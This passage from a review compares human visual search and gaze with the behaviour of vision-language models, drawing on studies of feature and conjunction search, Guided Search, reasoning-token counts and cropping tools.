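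*DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) trains a vision-language model to predict human fixations as a sequence of tokens. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses a model that, like people, sees sharply only around its current fixation. It makes this model follow recorded human scanpaths and compares the resulting descriptions with those of a model that sees the whole image sharply. Neither method compares human gaze with the attention weights a model uses to produce each word.

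A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares human scanpaths with a large vision-language model's attention token by token during description. The recordings that Takmaz and colleagues used would allow this comparison. Researchers could feed a speaker's own sentence to the model, so that the words and their order are the same for both, and record the gaze heads' attention at each word. They could then test whether the speaker's gaze in the second before a word matches the model's attention just before that word more closely than its attention before other words in the sentence.

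## Visual search in people and models

Free descriptions are hard to compare because there is no correct choice or order of objects to mention. In a visual search task, a researcher names a target, such as a yellow square, and asks whether it is in the picture, so each answer is either right or wrong. The researcher also controls the set size, which is the number of items in the display, and how closely the other items, called distractors, resemble the target. Because the researcher chooses the target, the task tests whether a person or model can find an object, but not how they decide which objects are worth describing.

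### Feature search and conjunction search

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, had six people search for a target on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In feature search, the target was a blue letter or an S, so a single feature set it apart. In conjunction search, the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so only the combination of the two set it apart.

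The researchers fitted a straight line to the response times:

response time = a + b × set size

Here a is a fixed time, and b is the search slope, the extra time for each added item. The table gives the slopes in milliseconds per item.

| Search | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| Conjunction | 28.7 | 67.1 |

On these lines, people needed about 0.54 seconds to find a feature target among 30 letters and 1.26 seconds to find a green T. In conjunction search, each extra letter added about twice as much time when the target was absent. We would expect this if people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target. With 30 items, they would check 15.5 on average if the target is present and all 30 if it is absent.

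Treisman and Gelade's feature-integration theory explains the difference between the two searches. People register simple features, such as colour and orientation, across the whole visual field at once, but they have to attend to one location at a time to combine a colour with a shape. Without this attention, they may combine features of different objects, an error similar to the wrong pairings in models' descriptions.

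People don't always check items one by one in a hard search, though. In another experiment, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. They took longer on average than in the conjunction search, but their response times didn't rise in a straight line with the number of items. Treisman and Gelade concluded that people moved their eyes around the display but could check several items at each stop. Even a straight-line rise in response times can have more than one cause. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* reports that slopes depend on both how many distractors people check and how long they spend on each.

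### Guided Search

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe later developed Guided Search, a theory in which features determine where people look for the target. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* gives the example of a driver who has forgotten where they parked their red car and only needs to check the red cars.

*Medium versus difficult visual search* explains that, in version 4.0 of the theory, each item's activation is the sum of how much it differs from the other items, how well it matches the target's features, and random noise. Suppose someone is looking for a green horizontal bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones, and each matching feature adds 1. The target gets 2 and every distractor gets 1. The person would go straight to the target if there were no noise, but noise gives some distractors higher activations than the target. The person checks those first, so the search takes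 longer but is still faster than checking items at random.

The invented attention scores for a red star, used earlier to explain interference in models, add up in the same way. But in Guided Search the sums determine the order in which a person checks items, while a model's softmax divides an attention head's weight among all items at once.

Features such as colour and orientation strongly guide people's visual search, while material guides it only weakly. Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) also list influences other than features, such as the layout of a scene and the value that people attach to certain items. The experiments on models mostly use scattered shapes or letters, so they hardly test these influences.

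### First tests on models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave search tasks to GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four always found a target with a unique colour among up to 50 distractors. In conjunction search, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and much lower with more.

Of the researchers discussed here, Campbell and colleagues were the first to attribute this to the binding problem. They argue that people avoid interference between objects that share features by dealing with them one at a time, which the models can't do.

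To test this, the researchers asked the models to describe scenes and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, so the number of objects alone did not explain the errors.

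The search experiment is weaker evidence for binding. The distractors were all identical in feature search but of two kinds in conjunction search, so the variety of distractors could have caused some of the difference. Treisman and Gelade had used the same distractors in both searches to rule this out. Campbell and colleagues also did not collect human search data.

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 90 people who saw each display for at most 1.5 seconds. The short exposure made people's accuracy comparable with a model's. The task was to say which quarter of the image contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o found a digit with a unique colour in 85% of cases, regardless of the number of items in the display. When it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or a 5 among 2s, its accuracy fell as the number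 of items grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell slightly with more items even when the target had a unique colour, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly throughout.

Training can reduce the limit on conjunction search. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 or 1,000 examples of the 2-and-5 task substantially improved its performance, even on displays with more distractors than it had seen in training. The improvement carried over to finding a T among Ls, but not to digits that differed in both shape and colour.

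The models in these two studies are several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Nine kinds of search

The largest comparison with people is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*. They tested 1,250 people online and three lightweight models from Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B. The task was to find a plain yellow square in flat images or a plain yellow cube in rendered 3D scenes. The images covered nine conditions and seven set sizes from 4 to 256, and half of them contained the target. Each model was given all 6,300 images ten times, with small changes to the prompt.

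The table covers the flat version and combines similar conditions. A miss is an "absent" answer when the target is there, and a false alarm is a "present" answer when it isn't.

| What sets the target apart | Distractors | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (three conditions) | Blue squares, blue circles or both | About as fast with many items as with few | Under 5% errors at every set size |
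| Shape (two conditions) | Yellow circles, with or without blue circles | Slower with more items, but still fairly easy | Very accurate, with more errors in large 3D scenes |
| Material | Textured yellow squares | Harder than shape | About 50% misses with 256 items |
| Colour and shape | Yellow circles and blue squares | Harder than shape | Over 50% false alarms with 256 items |
| Colour and shape, with extra distractors | The same plus blue circles | Easier than without the blue circles | Harder than without the blue circles |
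| Colour, shape and material | Blue squares, yellow circles and textured yellow squares | Hardest | Up to 79% misses in 3D |

Colour was easiest for both people and models, followed by shape and then material. Colour stayed easy for the models when the distractors were a mix of squares and circles, so variety among the distractors doesn't alone explain why conjunction search is difficult. Material may have been hardest partly because detail was lost, since the texture covered only a sixth of each object's surface.

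Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 combinations of condition and image type by error rate, and the rankings for people and models had a correlation of 0.82. People's response times predicted the models' errors even better, with a correlation of 0.91. These correlations are strong, but the flat and 3D versions of a condition are closely related. The conditions also range from very easy to very hard, so any observer that finds a unique colour easy and a triple conjunction hard would correlate fairly well with people.

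### Always "present" or always "absent"

The average error rates don't show a large difference between how people and models responded. People were more accurate when the target was absent, and usually slower, because they kept looking before they gave up. In hard displays, the models tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was there.

In the basic search for colour and shape, the models missed at most 9% of targets but gave false alarms in more than half of the largest displays with no target. With material, they almost never gave a false alarm but missed about half the targets. In the 3D triple conjunction, they answered "absent" to nearly everything, missing 79% of targets and giving almost no false alarms. This bias is not visible in the average error rate of about 40%, which is slightly better than guessing. These figures are averages over three models, so an individual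 model's bias could be stronger or weaker.

The models' accuracy also hardly depended on where the target was, while people did better near the centre. This seems to conflict with the trouble CLIP-type models have with off-centre objects, but the evidence that position hardly matters is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared locations within 126 sets of images, and the models made no errors in 71 of them. Those sets were counted as showing no effect of position, which pulled the average effect towards zero.

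### Reasoning tokens as a stand-in for response time

A model that answers in one word takes about the same time for an easy display as for a hard one, so its response time is a poor measure of its search. Some models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) measures effort by the number of tokens in that reasoning. The target was a red T among black Ts in feature search, and among red Ls and black Ts in conjunction search.

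Every model was perfect in feature search. The table shows accuracy in conjunction search with 32 items, where each figure rests on 50 displays.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

The failure that Campbell and colleagues found in GPT-4o is therefore not a fixed limit of vision-language models. But this test used at most 32 items, and nobody has reported how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 do with 256. Newer models have already replaced these two as well.

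GPT-5.5's token use roughly followed the human pattern. It stayed flat as items were added in feature search, but rose by 4.98 tokens per item in conjunction search when the target was present. Crowded displays might take more tokens because small letters are hard to read, so Wick blurred the images to different degrees. Mildly blurred letters took no more tokens than sharp ones, which suggests that difficulty reading the letters was not the main reason for the increase.

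Wick highlights a difference between people and GPT-5.5. In a public dataset of human searches, the slope was steeper for absent targets (25.7 milliseconds per item) than for present ones (9.2). GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, with a shallower slope for absent targets (2.94 tokens per item) than for present ones. Zhang and colleagues cite this reversal as support for their own finding about "present" and "absent" answers, but it concerns effort, not errors. It also disappeared in another of Wick's experiments, where GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls and its slope was steeper for absent targets (12.5) than for present ones (3.8), as in people.

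The studies also conflict on which errors models make. The weaker models in Wick's test almost always missed targets and rarely gave false alarms, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models gave many false alarms in their basic conjunction search. Vision-language models may have no common bias.

Counting reasoning tokens measures the difficulty of a search only if the model reasons. Opus 4.8 varies how much it writes, and it used a median of about five tokens per display in the conjunction search, so its low count doesn't mean that the search was easy. The count may also reflect a tendency to write more about busy pictures. Wick tested only 25 displays for each combination of conditions, enough to show the direction of a large effect but not its exact size.

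### What reasoning and zooming change

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. They argue that models fail where people would inspect a picture step by step, because a model's steps consist of text. Their tasks were finding the odd one out among geometric figures, counting up to eight shapes, and judging whether a rotated letter was mirrored, but they did not test visual search. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL, and newer models have since replaced all four.

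In all three tasks, the models were least accurate where people were slowest, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.97. This is consistent with the models lacking step-by-step processing, but response time also reflects general difficulty. In the geometry task, people and models made more errors on the same figures. People can also be slow without checking items one at a time, as Treisman and Gelade's results with ellipses showed.

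The counting task provides better evidence because Budny and colleagues varied whether the shapes overlapped and whether each had its own colour. When shapes overlapped, unique colours made the models more accurate but gave people no clear benefit. The researchers suggest that a model can use colours to refer to the shapes one by one in its text.

They then tested models that could reason at length and a version of OpenAI's o3 that could crop and rotate images. If a lack of serial processing causes the errors, these abilities should reduce them.

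| Shapes | Trained to reason in text | Able to crop and rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, each with its own colour | 99.7% correct | 100% correct |
| Separate, all one colour | Less benefit | 100% correct |
| Overlapping | No significant improvement | No significant improvement |

Text helped most when the model could name each shape by its colour, and cropping helped when it could cut each shape out. Cropping and rotating also gave near-perfect accuracy on rotated letters. Budny and colleagues call this causal evidence for a serial deficit. But besides adding steps, cropping enlarges a shape and removes its neighbours, and a rotation tool rotates the letter for the model. The failure with overlapping shapes could have a different cause, such as trouble seeing where one shape ends and the next begins.

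Wick's results also complicate the idea that models need text to make up for a missing visual process. Sonnet 4.6 reached 90% without reasoning, and reasoning added eight points, or four displays out of 50. Opus 4.8 reached 98% with almost no reasoning. These models seem to have become better at the search itself. No one has yet run the same model on Zhang and colleagues' largest displays with and without reasoning or zooming.

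### Whether similar errors mean similar mechanisms

Models and people could find the same displays hard without searching them in the same way. Suppose an observer examines every item at once, mistakes each distractor for the target with a small probability p, and answers "present" if anything looks like the target. With N distractors, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.27%, the observer gives a false alarm in 1% of displays with four distractors, 8% with 32 and 50% with 256. If the target has a unique colour, p is close to zero and the set size hardly matters. This observer therefore produces the basic contrast between feature and conjunction search without checking items one at a time or having any special trouble with binding. It would also produce many false alarms and few misses in large displays, as Zhang and colleagues' models did in the search for colour and shape.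 An observer that demanded stronger evidence before answering "present" would miss targets instead.

Limited precision can therefore explain much of the correlation between people and models. But it can't easily explain why the models did worse when Zhang and colleagues added blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares. With 128 items, this cut the number of yellow items, including the target, from 65 to 43. The display became easier for people, probably because they searched only the yellow items. It should also be easier for the observer in the example, because a blue circle shares neither colour nor shape with a yellow square and is hard to mistake for one.

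Interference between features does predict this. One of Campbell and colleagues' triplets is a blue square, a blue circle and a yellow circle, from which a model might wrongly report a yellow square, the target. In this condition, the models did tend to answer "present" when there was no target. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies, and interference doesn't explain why the models answered "absent" so often in the triple conjunction. But the pointer repairs in Qwen2-VL-7B, which reduced errors among objects with shared features, also suggest that interference occurs.

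Even if models have a binding problem like people's, they may not solve it the same way. People can search a subset of the items and keep looking when they are unsure. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no sign of doing either, though they had no chance to reason before answering.

Some similarities may instead come from what people and models have learned about the world. Burden and colleagues showed shaded spheres and asked for the one lit from the opposite direction to the rest. GPT-4o found it in 73% of cases when it was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above, and people also found it more easily when it was lit from below. Turning one kind of display upside down gives the other, so neither is harder in itself. People see scenes lit from above, and models are trained on images of them, which could make a sphere lit from below stand out to either.

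Wick made a similar comparison with bars, and the models differed from people. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than a vertical bar among tilted ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the most difficulty confirming that a set of vertical bars contained no tilted one. GPT-5.5 was always right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Opus 4.8 was right in only 51 of 100 displays, compared with 96 in the reverse case. The wording of the prompts may account for some of the difference, because one asked about a "tilted" bar and the other about a "vertical" one.
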